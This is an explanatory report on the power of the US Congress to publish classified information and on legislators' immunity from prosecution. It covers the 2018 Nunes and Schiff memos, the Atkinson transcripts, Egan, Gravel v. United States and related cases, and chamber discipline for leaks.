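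Donald McGahn, the White House counsel, wrote to Nunes on February 2. He acknowledged that the committee had sent the memo to the president under clause 11(g), but said that publication by Congress alone would raise constitutional concerns, so the White House would treat the vote as "a request for declassification". Trump granted the request, and the committee published the memo in full that day.

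Under clause 11(g), the committee may publish the information if the president does not object within five days. Under McGahn's reading, the committee has merely asked for declassification, so the information stays secret until the president agrees to release it.

In a footnote, McGahn listed earlier cases in which Congress had asked presidents to declassify material, including the Senate Intelligence Committee's April 2014 vote on the CIA torture report. That committee, led by Feinstein, had made a request, whereas the House committee had voted to publish. McGahn was using Feinstein's approach as a precedent, as Point of Order had warned a later president might do.

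Nunes had little reason to argue, since the declassification gave him what he wanted sooner. Point of Order's *Marking Time on the Nunes Memo (with update)* calculated that if the White House received notice on January 30, the committee could publish on its own authority between February 5 and February 7. The exact date depended on whether weekend days counted, since the House traditionally does not count Sundays and the rule does not mention Saturdays.

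In a statement that the House Intelligence Committee (2018) issued with the memo, Nunes said Americans had a "right to know when officials in crucial institutions are abusing their authority".

The Congressional Research Service later wrote that McGahn "objected" to the release. His letter disputed Congress's power to publish on its own, but this was not an objection under clause 11(g), and the letter also announced the memo's declassification.

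### The reply and the letter of February 9

On February 5 the committee voted unanimously to publish the Democratic memo. Schiff told reporters that the Republicans had been "getting hammered" for hiding it after they had called for full transparency, according to CBS News. Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, welcomed the vote. But Gilbert described the committee as sending the memo to the White House "for approval and release" in *Schiff Memo Could Show Both Sides of the Story* (2018). That description matches McGahn's view of the procedure, but it is not how the rule works.

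This time Trump did not agree to immediate release. In a second letter from the White House (2018), dated February 9, McGahn wrote that the president was "inclined to declassify" the memo but was "unable to do so at this time" because it contained especially sensitive passages. He enclosed a letter from Wray and Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, who had highlighted every passage that raised security or law enforcement concerns and drawn red boxes around the most serious ones. McGahn invited the committee to revise the memo with the Justice Department's help and resubmit it.

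In Just Security's *It is up to House Intel Committee, not Trump*, Marty Lederman argued that Trump had no power to block the memo, though many news organizations reported that he had done so. Trump had not objected personally in writing, and even McGahn had not claimed that the threat outweighed any public interest in the memo. Lederman calculated that the five days ended on Saturday, February 10, and as of the following day he knew of no certification. Under the House's rules, the committee was then free to publish the memo without redactions. If neither weekend day counted, the deadline was Monday, February 12, but the argument is the same. Point of Order's *HPSCI Doesn't Need Don McGahn's Permission to Release Schiff Memo* reached the same conclusion and urged the committee to make clear that it did not accept McGahn's position.

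Lederman and Point of Order were right about the rule's wording, but McGahn's letter served much the same purpose as an objection, since it was in writing and gave reasons. Cranston had feared in 1976 that someone would act without the president's knowledge, but Trump evidently knew about the letter. However, by leaving the letter to his lawyer, Trump could delay the memo without certifying anything himself.

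### Why the Democrats negotiated

Schiff wanted his memo reviewed before publication. On January 29 he had wanted the FBI and the Justice Department to examine both memos, and he had warned that the Republicans were putting intelligence sources at risk. Releasing his own memo unchecked two weeks later would have been inconsistent with that position. At the February 5 meeting he again said he wanted the two agencies to vet his memo.

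He did tell reporters after that meeting that he worried the White House would make "political redactions". He therefore wanted the agencies to report separately on the cuts they thought necessary, which would show whether the White House had added others. The marked copy from Rosenstein and Wray gave him something to compare with any later demands.

Even if the committee was free to publish the memo, as Lederman concluded, Schiff and the other Democrats may not have been able to publish it on their own. According to Point of Order, the chair could probably release a document on the committee's behalf after the five days, but any other member would need the chair's permission or another committee vote. The chair was Nunes, whose claims the memo attacked.

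The committee released the memo on February 24, 19 days after the vote. WTVR (2018) reported that by then Schiff and the FBI had negotiated redactions and the White House had approved the result. Schiff said it was "important for the public to see the facts", according to WSVN (2018), and accused the White House of trying to bury the memo for as long as it could.

The redactions affect all seven pages of the main text and removed some of the evidence that readers most needed to judge the dispute. The Democrats wrote that several independent sources had supported Steele's reporting on Page, but the examples that followed are blacked out. So is their example of the valuable intelligence that the surveillance had produced. Officials may have had good reasons for each cut, since details of this kind can identify a source, and the Democrats themselves described the talks as conducted in good faith.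 But the Republican memo was released in full, so the public could read all of its accusation and only part of the Democrats' defense.

Pelosi (2018), in *Pelosi Statement on Release of House Intelligence Committee Democrats' Memo*, blamed the administration for "undue delay" and said it had declassified the memo. But the committee's own Democrats, in the fact sheet *HPSCI Minority Memorandum on FISA and the Russia Investigation* (2018), explained that officials had declassified nothing new. Reviewers had removed whatever was still classified and left in what Trump's earlier decision on the Nunes memo had already made public. So although the committee twice voted to disclose classified information, it waited to publish each memo until the executive no longer considered anything in it secret.

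### The Atkinson transcripts

On March 24, 2026, the committee voted to release transcripts of two closed hearings from 2019. The witness was Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had handled the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. The committee's chairman at the time of the vote was Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican who had attended the meeting of January 29, 2018.

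One of the transcripts was classified. The House Intelligence Committee announced that it would publish both after the Office of the Director of National Intelligence completed its "standard classification review". The office returned the transcripts on the evening of April 10, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) published them on April 13, 20 days after the vote. Crawford thanked the director, Tulsi Gabbard, for moving quickly.

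The committee's announcements do not support counting this as a second use of clause 11(g). Neither cites a House rule or mentions a notice to the president or a five-day wait. They describe the ordinary negotiated route, in which an agency declassifies material that a committee wants to publish. The committee may still have relied on the clause's opening provision, which requires only the committee's own vote when the administration is not asking for secrecy. Legis1's *House Intelligence Committee Votes to Unseal 2019 Atkinson Transcripts* (2026) reports that the committee also amended its rules at the meeting and suggests that the change may govern later releases.

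Crawford argued that intelligence agencies too often hide behind "the veil of overclassification" and that Americans should be able to judge the testimony for themselves. His party also had a clear interest in the release, since Republicans had long accused Schiff, who chaired the committee in 2019, of keeping the testimony secret for political reasons. According to Legis1, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat in 2026, had been calling for the release of the intelligence assessments on Venezuela and Iran.

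At the same meeting, the Republicans voted to give the Justice Department classified transcripts for a criminal inquiry into former CIA director John Brennan. The Democrats objected that they had received the material only days earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ inquiry into John Brennan intensifies after House sends classified transcripts* (2026).

### Releases the president could accept

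The House has used its rule most easily when the committee's majority and the president wanted the same thing. The Nunes memo was released without redactions in four days, against the advice of the Justice Department and the FBI, because Trump supported it. The administration also supported releasing the Atkinson transcripts, whichever authority the committee used. The House came closest to a real conflict with the president over the Democratic memo. Both parties on the committee had voted to release it. The president wanted parts removed but avoided formally objecting, and the committee accepted redactions. Neither chamber is known to have completed a release after a president formally objected.

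When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the record in 2023, the only use of the House rule it could identify was the 2018 episode. It identified none from 2019 and 2020, when a Democratic majority opposed to President Trump might have been expected to use the rule more aggressively. Schiff, who chaired the committee in those years, knew the procedure well and had seen the White House reinterpret it to his disadvantage.

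## Can a president lawfully forbid Congress to publish?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president can lawfully stop Congress from publishing classified information. The Constitution does not say who controls national security secrets, so each branch infers its authority from broader powers. Congress probably has the better legal argument, at least when a chamber follows its own rules. But a president who loses the argument can still share fewer secrets with Congress.

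### The president's argument

The president commands the armed forces, heads the executive branch and deals with foreign governments. Executive branch lawyers argue that a president cannot do these jobs without deciding who learns the government's secrets and when.

Randolph Moss, a Justice Department lawyer, made this case at length in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Disclosure of Classified Information to Congress* (1998), the record of two hearings on a related dispute. In 1997 the Senate had passed a bill directing the president to tell federal employees that they could give Congress evidence of wrongdoing even if it was classified. The Clinton administration called the provision unconstitutional, and Congress reduced it to a statement of opinion.

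Moss argued that presidents had claimed control over secrets since George Washington. In 1792 the House investigated a disastrous army expedition under General Arthur St. Clair and asked for the records. Washington's cabinet agreed that he could refuse to hand over papers if releasing them would harm the public. Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service, who testified against Moss, pointed out that Washington then gave the House everything.

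Moss's best argument was that no general rule can weigh secrecy against oversight in advance, because nobody knows what the secret or the crisis will be. He imagined a foreign leader who offers the president information for a negotiation, on the promise that it will never leave the room. If the interpreter could take it to Congress, the president would have broken that promise and would find it harder to negotiate in future.

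The example is even stronger when Congress publishes the secret, because hostile governments can then read it too. The executive also has to protect people. In May 2014, government lawyers in a lawsuit over the CIA torture report and related papers asked a court for more time, arguing in part that officials would need to arrange security for Americans overseas after finishing a declassification review (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Section 8 provides no time for such security arrangements.

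In other ways, the 1998 arguments do not apply to publication. Moss objected mainly to letting junior officials bypass the president, which does not happen when a committee votes to publish. The senators stressed that the secrets would stay with people authorized to hear them, which would not be true if Congress published them.

In a 2018 White House letter about the Nunes memo, Donald McGahn wrote that the executive entrusts secrets to committees "on the assumption" that they will protect them. On this view, a committee that publishes a secret breaks the terms on which the executive shared it.

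### What *Egan* decided

McGahn cited only one court case, the same one in both letters. It concerned Thomas Egan, a laborer at a naval facility in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and because he had left two gun convictions off his job application. Egan lost his job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints.

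In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that the law did not allow the Merit Systems Protection Board to review the Navy's reasons for denying a security clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun called this a "narrow question." Congress was not a party to the dispute, and nobody had published anything.

Executive lawyers rely on Blackmun's explanation of why the president controls clearances. He wrote that the president's authority to classify national security information and control access to it comes primarily from the role of commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". The president can therefore act without a statute, but it does not follow that the president can ignore one. Blackmun also wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has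 provided otherwise".

Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, traced the passage to the Justice Department's brief. The department had written that the president's authority flowed "directly" from the Constitution, but Blackmun wrote "primarily". Fisher argues that either word leaves room for Congress to limit the authority by law. Officials have nevertheless cited *Egan* for much broader claims. In 2007 Attorney General Michael Mukasey cited it in telling House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that the president had constitutional control over national security information.

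At the 1998 hearings, Fisher placed *Egan* in the middle category of a framework that Justice Robert Jackson had set out in 1952. Jackson wrote that presidents have the most power when they act with Congress's approval and the least when they act against its will. In between, when Congress has said nothing, they act in a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have authority.

That helps Congress when it has passed a law, but Section 8 and clause 11(g) are not laws. Each is one chamber's rule, which neither the other chamber nor the president had to approve. A president's lawyers could therefore argue that Congress as a whole has not "provided otherwise", so Congress needs further grounds for publishing under these rules.

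### Congress's argument

The Constitution lets each chamber of Congress make rules for its own proceedings and requires each to publish a journal, except for parts that "in their Judgment require Secrecy". The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, notes that the word "secrecy" appears nowhere else in the Constitution. Peter Raven-Hansen, a law professor who testified in 1998, argued that Congress therefore holds the only explicit constitutional power to keep government information secret.

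The clause, however, covers only a chamber's journal, which records what the chamber did. It shows that the framers trusted legislators to judge what to keep secret about their own work, but it does not expressly permit them to publish an agency's files.

Members also claim a duty to inform the public. In 1885 Woodrow Wilson, then a scholar of government, ranked this function above lawmaking (Congressional Research Service oversight manual, 2014). His view is influential, but the Constitution does not mention an informing function. It does explicitly give Congress national security powers, including the powers to declare war and to raise and fund armies, and supporters of Congress argue that the president cannot have exclusive control over information about these subjects.

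Another argument is that classification rules bind only the executive branch. Just Security's *The White House Latest Move to Undermine Congressional Authority* describes classification as a system the executive built for itself, which applies to Congress only to the extent Congress chooses.

The most useful support may be a statute in the U.S. Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, which directs the House and the Senate each to set up procedures, "by rule or resolution of such House", to protect the classified information that the intelligence committees receive from unauthorized disclosure. Congress has therefore left the protection of these secrets to each chamber's rules, which partly fills the gap that *Egan* leaves. If a chamber approves a disclosure under those rules, it is hard to call the disclosure unauthorized. But the passage does not mention publishing secrets, so the president's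 lawyers could read it as requiring only secrecy.

One chamber's vote to publish probably does not need the president's signature, because the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* requires a measure to go to the president only when it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress. A vote to declassify a document would be more doubtful without that signature, since it would change what executive officials may lawfully do with the document.

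### How the executive's position changed

President Ford claimed no legal power to stop the Church Committee in 1975. According to the Cato Institute, his administration also did not try to challenge the committee's final report in court after its publication in April 1976. A government has little to gain by suing over secrets that are already public, so Cato goes too far in treating the lack of a challenge as an admission that Congress had the authority to publish.

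George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, raised a concern while the Senate was considering Resolution 400. Point of Order's *Does the Obama Administration Challenge the Senate’s Authority to Release Classified Information* quotes a legislative history of the resolution that says Bush felt the disclosure provision "might conflict with the statute" requiring him to protect intelligence sources and methods. His objection was based on a law, which Congress could change, not on the president's constitutional powers.

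The executive branch may have pushed harder in private. The Cipher Brief reports that the CIA and the White House strongly resisted giving the new committee authority over disclosure. Senators therefore created the committee by resolution, which lacks the force of law, to avoid an immediate constitutional fight.

Point of Order reports no known challenge by any administration to either chamber's procedure in the decades that followed. President Carter ordered agencies in 1978 to keep both intelligence committees fully informed, and Congress wrote that duty into law in 1980. Presidents went on sharing secrets with committees whose published rules allowed disclosure, which weakens McGahn's claim that the executive had assumed otherwise. But presidents had little reason to challenge a power that neither chamber was using.

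Meanwhile, the Justice Department was making broader claims about secrecy. In a 1989 court brief, it wrote that the president must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over national security information in the executive branch, and its lawyers repeated the phrase in 1996. Moss defended this position in 1998 but conceded that no provision of the Constitution gives the president exclusive authority over such information. He also agreed that the Supreme Court had never ruled directly on the dispute.

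In 2014 the government came closer to denying that Congress could publish on its own, in two filings in the American Civil Liberties Union's suit to obtain the torture report from the CIA. Higgins (2014) wrote for the agency in *Declaration of Neal Higgins* that the Senate Intelligence Committee "would be required" to submit its report for declassification review before releasing it. Justice Department lawyers later called the review "a necessary precursor to public release".

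Point of Order doubted that the Obama administration meant to reject Section 8. Neither filing mentioned it, perhaps because the writers did not know about it or thought the committee had promised a review. The committee had promised one in 2009, but Higgins gave a different reason. He wrote that the executive had originated and classified the information, so the committee's control over the document did not extend to its classification.

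Higgins was right about classification, but a committee can disclose information without declassifying it. He had little need to consider what the Senate could do, because he was trying to show that the CIA had no right to release the report. One might expect him to have known about Section 8, since he had worked for the Senate committee until June 2013, but two of the committee's members did not know about it that year.

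McGahn's letters in 2018 went further because he was responding to actual votes under clause 11(g). On February 2 he wrote that publication by Congress alone raised "significant separation of powers concerns". A week later, the White House (2018) called those concerns "serious" in the letter about the Democrats' reply. McGahn still did not say that the House rule was unconstitutional or that the committee would break the law by publishing. He avoided both questions by treating each vote as a request for declassification.

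Congress's own researchers have not adopted McGahn's view. In December 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that under some procedures Congress "retains the final authority" over whether to release information. The release of the Atkinson transcripts in 2026 did not test his claim, because the executive branch reviewed them first.

### Why a court would probably avoid the question

A president could ask a judge to stop a committee from publishing, but the Speech or Debate Clause would be a serious obstacle because the president would be suing over a legislative act. Newspapers lack that protection, and they still won in 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers. Moss quoted Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case, which said the executive has a duty to protect its own secrets, but Stewart voted against the government.

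The question could also arise after publication. Suppose an agency revoked an employee's clearance for discussing a finding that a committee had published. The employee could argue that the committee had lawfully made the finding public, but *Egan* would make it hard to get a court to review the agency's decision.

A direct conflict between a statute and the president would give judges a clearer question. In 1998 Bob Kerrey, the committee's vice chairman, asked the witnesses to imagine that Congress had passed the whistleblower provision over a veto and the president had sued to stop an employee from using it. Fisher expected the Supreme Court to uphold the law. Moss thought the justices would either side with the president or avoid deciding the case.

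Judges have avoided similar questions. In 1983 President Reagan required employees with access to secrets to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Congress responded by barring the use of federal money to carry out the policy. A district judge ruled in 1988 that Congress had intruded on the president's powers. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling the next year, in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel*, and told lower courts to be "extremely careful not to issue unnecessary constitutional rulings". The judge then dismissed the case without deciding who was right. In an earlier dispute over information about AT&T, an appeals court guided a House committee and the Justice Department toward a settlement.

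Both branches also have reasons to stay out of court. If the president lost, every later committee could cite the ruling when it wanted to publish. If Congress lost, its committees could no longer use the threat of publication in negotiations.

### Withholding the next secret

A president can retaliate without going to court by restricting Congress's access to classified information, as Ford did to the Pike Committee. On October 5, 2001, amid allegations that members of Congress had leaked information, President George W. Bush limited classified briefings to eight congressional leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *Informing Congress* (2002) reports that members of both chambers opposed the order almost unanimously. Bush suspended it after five days.

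His retreat suggests that an open cutoff is hard to sustain when a president needs Congress's support. Agencies could more easily share a little less without announcing it. Members would have trouble objecting, because they would not know what they were missing.

The president's legal duty to keep the intelligence committees informed limits this kind of retaliation. The president must also ensure that the committees promptly learn of illegal intelligence activity. But Moss did not consider these duties absolute. When Senator Charles Robb of Virginia asked whether a president could withhold evidence of wrongdoing even from those committees, Moss answered that in very rare cases the president must have the final say, even if the information "arguably relates to wrongdoing".

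Just Security points out that Congress can respond by cutting funds or holding up the president's nominees. A Senate majority willing to overrule the president on disclosure would also have enough votes to reject nominees, but it would first have to discover that the executive was withholding information.

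## Can a legislator be prosecuted for revealing a secret?

Prosecutors cannot charge a member of Congress for reading a secret document aloud in a floor speech or at a committee hearing, but they may be able to charge the member for giving it to a publisher. The difference comes from the Speech or Debate Clause, which says that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for their speech or debate in either chamber. The member's own chamber can still punish them. The leading case on secrets began when Senator Mike Gravel, an Alaska Democrat, put the Pentagon Papers into the record of a subcommittee on public buildings.

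### The hearing of June 29, 1971

Gravel first tried to read the papers on the Senate floor. He told The Intercept in 2014 that he had fitted himself with a colostomy bag so he would not need breaks, but an unexpected procedural move stopped him. He then called a late-night hearing of the Subcommittee on Buildings and Grounds, which he chaired, with almost no notice to its other members.

He read from the papers for some time, but he was dyslexic and overcome with emotion, and he then asked for unanimous consent to put the text in the record. "And there was no one there to object," he recalled. All 47 volumes went in, and he handed out copies to reporters.

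The Justice Department later argued that the meeting was unauthorized and had nothing to do with public buildings. Gravel suggested that the cost of the war had left less money for public buildings. A district judge declined to examine whether he was right, because courts generally do not question the purposes of legislative work.

Some weeks after the hearing, newspapers reported that Gravel had arranged for Beacon Press, a Boston publisher owned by the Unitarian Universalist Association, to publish the papers as a book. A federal grand jury was already investigating how the study had become public. It subpoenaed Leonard Rodberg, who had joined Gravel's staff on the day of the hearing and helped run it, and the director of another publisher that Gravel's aides had approached. Gravel went to court to stop the questioning.

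### What the justices protected

The Supreme Court decided *Gravel v. United States* (1972) exactly a year after the hearing. The justices split 5 to 4 over other questions. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that Gravel's claim to immunity for what he did at the hearing was "incontrovertible", and by then the government seemed to have stopped disputing it.

White also extended the immunity to Rodberg. He reasoned that members cannot do their work without aides, so the law should treat a senator and an aide "as one". An aide has immunity for anything that would be a protected legislative act if the senator did it. But this immunity belongs to the senator, who can waive it even if the aide objects.

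The deal with Beacon Press had no such protection. White wrote that private publication was "in no way essential to the deliberations of the Senate", which already had the hearing record. The grand jury could therefore question Rodberg about the deal. The justices found that the lower court had limited the questions too much, although Just Security has described the Court as blocking the subpoena.

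White decided that the Speech or Debate Clause would not excuse publishing the papers if it was a crime, but he did not decide whether it was one. Prosecutors never charged Gravel.

White also did not decide what would happen if a whole chamber, rather than one member, ordered a document published, a question that matters for votes under Section 8 and clause 11(g).

### The dissents

Justice William Brennan, joined by William Douglas and Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority had left out one of a legislator's main duties, telling the public what the government is doing. He pointed out that Congress pays for members' mail to constituents and holds televised hearings for the same purpose. He also cited an episode from 1797, when a grand jury in Virginia condemned Representative Samuel Cabell and others for newsletters that criticized the administration's policy toward France. Thomas Jefferson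 wrote a protest, which James Madison helped revise, arguing that judges and the executive should not interfere with members' communications with their constituents.

White relied instead on English law, under which a speech in Parliament was immune but a publisher who reprinted it could be liable. Brennan answered that the English protection arose partly from a case about publication. In 1686 a court had fined a former speaker of the House of Commons £10,000 for publishing a report on the Commons' behalf.

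Douglas added that the First Amendment protected Beacon Press whether or not the Speech or Debate Clause did. The papers were already in a public record, and he saw no difference between reprinting a paragraph of that record and reprinting a whole book of it.

Oddly, under the majority's rule, a senator who helped to print the subcommittee's record might have to answer to a grand jury, even though anyone could read that record. White's narrower reading has the advantage of tying the immunity to legislative work, whereas Brennan's might cover almost anything a politician says to voters. The distinction also matters less than it did in 1971, because both chambers now broadcast their floor proceedings and a member who reveals a secret there reaches the public without a publisher.

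### Which acts count as legislative?

Speech and debate in either chamber are always protected. Under White's test, any other act is protected only if it is "an integral part of the deliberative and communicative processes" through which members take part in committee and chamber proceedings. Those proceedings must concern legislation or another matter that the Constitution assigns to Congress.

The D.C. Circuit's *In re Sealed Case* (2023) sets out three protections for a member whose act passes the test. Nobody can sue or prosecute the member for the act, prosecutors cannot use it as evidence in a case about something else, and nobody outside Congress can make the member answer questions about it.

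Three other Supreme Court cases show where the protection ends. The first, *United States v. Brewster* (1972), concerned a former senator accused of taking bribes. The Court allowed the prosecution because the government could prove the bribery without examining what he had done as a legislator. By the same reasoning, prosecutors could charge a member who took a foreign government's money to reveal a secret, as long as they could prove the deal without using the speech that revealed it as evidence.

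*Doe v. McMillan* (1973) arose from a House committee report that named schoolchildren in Washington, D.C. The members who approved the report were immune from the parents' lawsuit, but the officials who distributed it to the public had no automatic immunity, even though the House had ordered its publication. The decision partly resolves the question White had left open. A vote under Section 8 would protect the senators who cast it, but might not fully protect whoever distributed the document.

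In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a scientist sued Senator William Proxmire for ridiculing his federally funded research. The Court held that Proxmire's newsletters and press release were not protected, although he would have been immune for saying the same things in the Senate.

Applied to the ways a member might reveal a secret, these cases give the following results.

| What the member does | Immune from prosecution? | Why |
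|---|---|---|
| Speaks on the floor | Yes | The Constitution protects this directly. |
| Speaks or submits a document at a committee hearing | Yes | Gravel did both. |
| Writes or approves a committee report | Yes | Reports are part of legislative work, but people who distribute them publicly may be liable. |
| Inserts text in the Congressional Record | Almost certainly | This resembles Gravel's use of the subcommittee record. Reprinting the text elsewhere is a separate act. |
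| Issues a press release | No | *Hutchinson* |
| Gives a television interview | Almost certainly not | *Brewster* treats speeches outside Congress as political activity. |
| Posts on social media | Probably not | The Supreme Court has not ruled on this, but a post does much the same job as a newsletter. |
| Calls a reporter | Almost certainly not | In *Gravel*, the majority did not treat informing the public as a legislative act. |
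| Passes documents to an aide | Sometimes | It depends on the purpose and on whether handing them over is itself a crime. |

The last case is the hardest to judge. The immunity generally covers giving an aide papers for a hearing, because that is normal preparation. But White also wrote that neither a senator nor an aide may break "an otherwise valid criminal law" while preparing for a legislative act. Prosecutors could argue that a member committed a crime by giving a classified file to an aide who lacks a clearance, even if the hearing that followed was fully protected.

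### Getting the words into the record

The immunity does not guarantee a member the chance to speak. A member who wants to insert a document without reading it needs unanimous consent, on the floor or in committee. Colleagues usually give it as a formality, but any of them could refuse if they knew what the document was. In that case, Gravel said, "you've got to read the whole thing."

Reading a long document aloud in full can be impossible. Douglas cited an estimate that the Pentagon Papers contained seven million words, which would take about 32 days to read without a break at 150 words a minute. A member could more practically read a shorter document or give a summary in their own words. Gravel also had his own copy of the papers, while a senator who has only read a file in a secure room would have to speak largely from memory.

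The chair must also recognize the member. A senator who picks a quiet moment may be able to hold the floor for hours, but representatives usually get much less time. A five-minute speech is long enough to reveal that a program exists, but not to present much evidence about it.

Colleagues who expect the disclosure can also try to close the session. Any two senators can do this, while the House would have to vote on it. The member could still speak in the closed session and would still be immune, but the public would not hear the speech. Surprise therefore matters a great deal, and a member who asks colleagues for advice beforehand risks losing it.

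When Mark Udall was considering reading out the CIA torture report in 2014, Gravel advised him to "call a subcommittee meeting like I did, late at night". Udall chaired an Armed Services subcommittee. Senate rules required a week's notice of a hearing, but a committee or subcommittee could shorten that for good cause. The Intercept saw a big advantage in this route because Udall might be able to enter the full report into the record instead of reading part of the summary. The Armed Services Committee's lawyers would not say whether a subcommittee chairman could authorize such a hearing alone.

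Gravel thought senators were deterred mainly by what their colleagues would think, and that this no longer applied to Udall, who had just lost his seat. But in 2013, before he lost, Udall had said that he had done everything "short of leaking classified information" to expose surveillance and would not go that far. He may simply have thought leaking was wrong.

### Who remains exposed

Outside the immunity, several criminal laws could apply. The 1971 grand jury was looking into possible violations of four sections of Title 18 of the US Code:

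- Section 793, part of the Espionage Act, on gathering and transmitting national defense information
- Section 641, on taking government property or records
- Section 2071, on concealing or removing public records
- Section 371, on conspiracy

Other laws cover particular kinds of secret. Section 798 of the same title protects communications intelligence, the Intelligence Identities Protection Act protects the names of covert agents, and the Atomic Energy Act protects Restricted Data.

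The employee who gave the member the information is usually in the most legal danger. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Defense Department official who leaked the Pentagon Papers, faced charges that could have put him in prison for decades. A judge dismissed them in 1973 because of government misconduct, not because Gravel had made the papers part of a Senate record.

The member may also have to help investigators find the source. White wrote that a grand jury could question Rodberg about where the papers came from, as long as the questions did not concern a legislative act. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented only on the question of sources, read the ruling as applying to members too. He warned that a vindictive administration could use grand juries to force members to identify informants, including people who had committed no crime. He also objected that neither side had properly argued the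 point. The government's lawyer had come close to conceding that prosecutors could not ask a senator about sources. Brennan thought employees would stop reporting wrongdoing if Congress could not promise them confidentiality.

Investigators may also look for the source in the member's files. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017) describes a split among the appeals courts. The D.C. Circuit holds that the immunity prevents the government from seeing protected documents. The Third and Ninth Circuits hold that, at least in criminal cases, investigators may look at them but not use them as evidence. Investigators could identify a source under either rule, but much more easily under the second.

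Aides are better protected than sources, but only for work that would be immune if the member did it. An aide who calls a reporter has no more protection than the member would. Outside publishers cannot rely on the member's immunity, so they depend mainly on the First Amendment. The Pentagon Papers ruling stopped the government from blocking publication, but did not settle whether it could prosecute the newspapers afterward.

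### Court decisions since 2023

The D.C. Circuit's 2023 case concerned Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican whose phone the FBI seized while investigating attempts to overturn the 2020 election. Perry claimed immunity for 2,219 messages, arguing that a member who gathers information informally before a vote is always performing a legislative act. The district judge had ruled that informal information gathering is never a legislative act unless the chamber has authorized the inquiry.

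The appeals court rejected both positions. It protected messages to other members about how to vote, but told the judge to apply the *Gravel* test to each of Perry's messages to people outside Congress. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote separately that the ruling still allowed protection for "informal, non-coercive information gathering", according to Courthouse News Service. A member who quietly talks to employees of a secret program therefore cannot know in advance whether those conversations are protected, which makes a formal committee investigation safer.

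In *United States of America v. LaMonica McIver* (August 26, 2026), the Third Circuit considered a member of Congress's inspection of a government facility. McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, visited an immigration detention center in Newark in May 2025. Prosecutors charged her with assaulting and impeding federal officers as they arrested the city's mayor outside. The judges agreed that fact-finding on such a visit is legislative, inside or outside the gates, but ruled that striking or grabbing an officer is not. They let two of the three charges proceed and sent the third back because it covered a wider range of conduct, some of which might be protected.

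McIver also asked for something like the broad immunity for official acts that the Supreme Court gave presidents in 2024. All three judges refused, so members still have to rely on the narrower protection for legislative acts. The majority also held that she could not appeal before trial on her claim of political retaliation. Judge Thomas Ambro dissented on that point and on one of the charges. A member who breaks a law while investigating a program may therefore have to stand trial before an appeals court considers whether the administration was retaliating.

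Threats can pressure members even when a prosecution would probably fail. On November 9, 2026, the White House counsel, Will Scharf, warned Robert Garcia, the incoming Democratic chair of the House oversight committee, that planned investigations "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Two days later, a US attorney in Texas began sending Garcia and four Democratic senators demands to preserve records. Vladeck called the threats "as offensive as they are empty" in *264. Congressional Oversight Isn't a Crime* (2026). He is probably right about authorized committee investigations, but members who receive such demands may still need lawyers.

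Officials can also penalize legislators without prosecuting them. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy officer, sued in 2026 after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened his military pension because he had criticized the administration, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also sued in September, over former special counsel Jack Smith's obtaining her phone records during his investigation of Trump, according to Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026).

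### The names in the Epstein files

The timing of events shows that some reports in February 2026 were not quite accurate in suggesting that a representative had used the immunity to reveal secret names from the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender.

On February 9, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, read less redacted versions of the Epstein files at a Justice Department office. They found six men whose names the department had blacked out in the public versions. Massie said he would give the department more time to release the names but signaled that he would read them on the House floor if necessary, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Epstein Probe Amps Up Amid File Reviews, Depositions* (2026). The department removed those redactions late that night.

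Khanna read out the names the next day. In the speech, published in the Congressional Record as *Decoding Epstein Files* (2026), he said the department had already revealed them. The names had also been redacted rather than classified, under a law that required the department to publish most of the files. The episode is therefore better evidence that threatening to use the immunity can work. However, Massie had also pointed the documents out to officials, who may have acted because they saw a mistake.

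It also showed how the immunity can leave other people without a remedy. Khanna did not accuse the six men of specific crimes, but he called them all "wealthy, powerful men" whom the department was hiding, and none of them could successfully sue him for saying so in the House. The deputy attorney general later said that some of them were "completely random people" whom the FBI had picked for a lineup years earlier and who had no connection to Epstein. CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files* reports that he was probably referring to four of the six.

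3 News Now's *Rep. Ro Khanna names 6 individuals whose names were redacted* shows that Khanna also posted the six names on X. His immunity for the speech probably did not cover that post. If he had revealed classified information in both, he could have been prosecuted for the post but not for the speech.

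## How does Congress punish members and staff who leak?

Members who are immune from prosecution can still face punishment from their own chamber. In the main cases between 1974 and 1995, neither chamber censured or expelled a member for leaking. Some members instead lost a committee seat or access to secrets, and an official who had helped one of them lost his security clearance.

### What the chambers can do

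The Constitution gives each chamber the sole authority to punish and expel its members, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee on Ethics* (2021) explains. Expulsion takes a two-thirds vote. In written testimony, Maskell (2021) names censure and the milder reprimand as the other common penalties in the House. The House can also fine members or take away their seniority or privileges.

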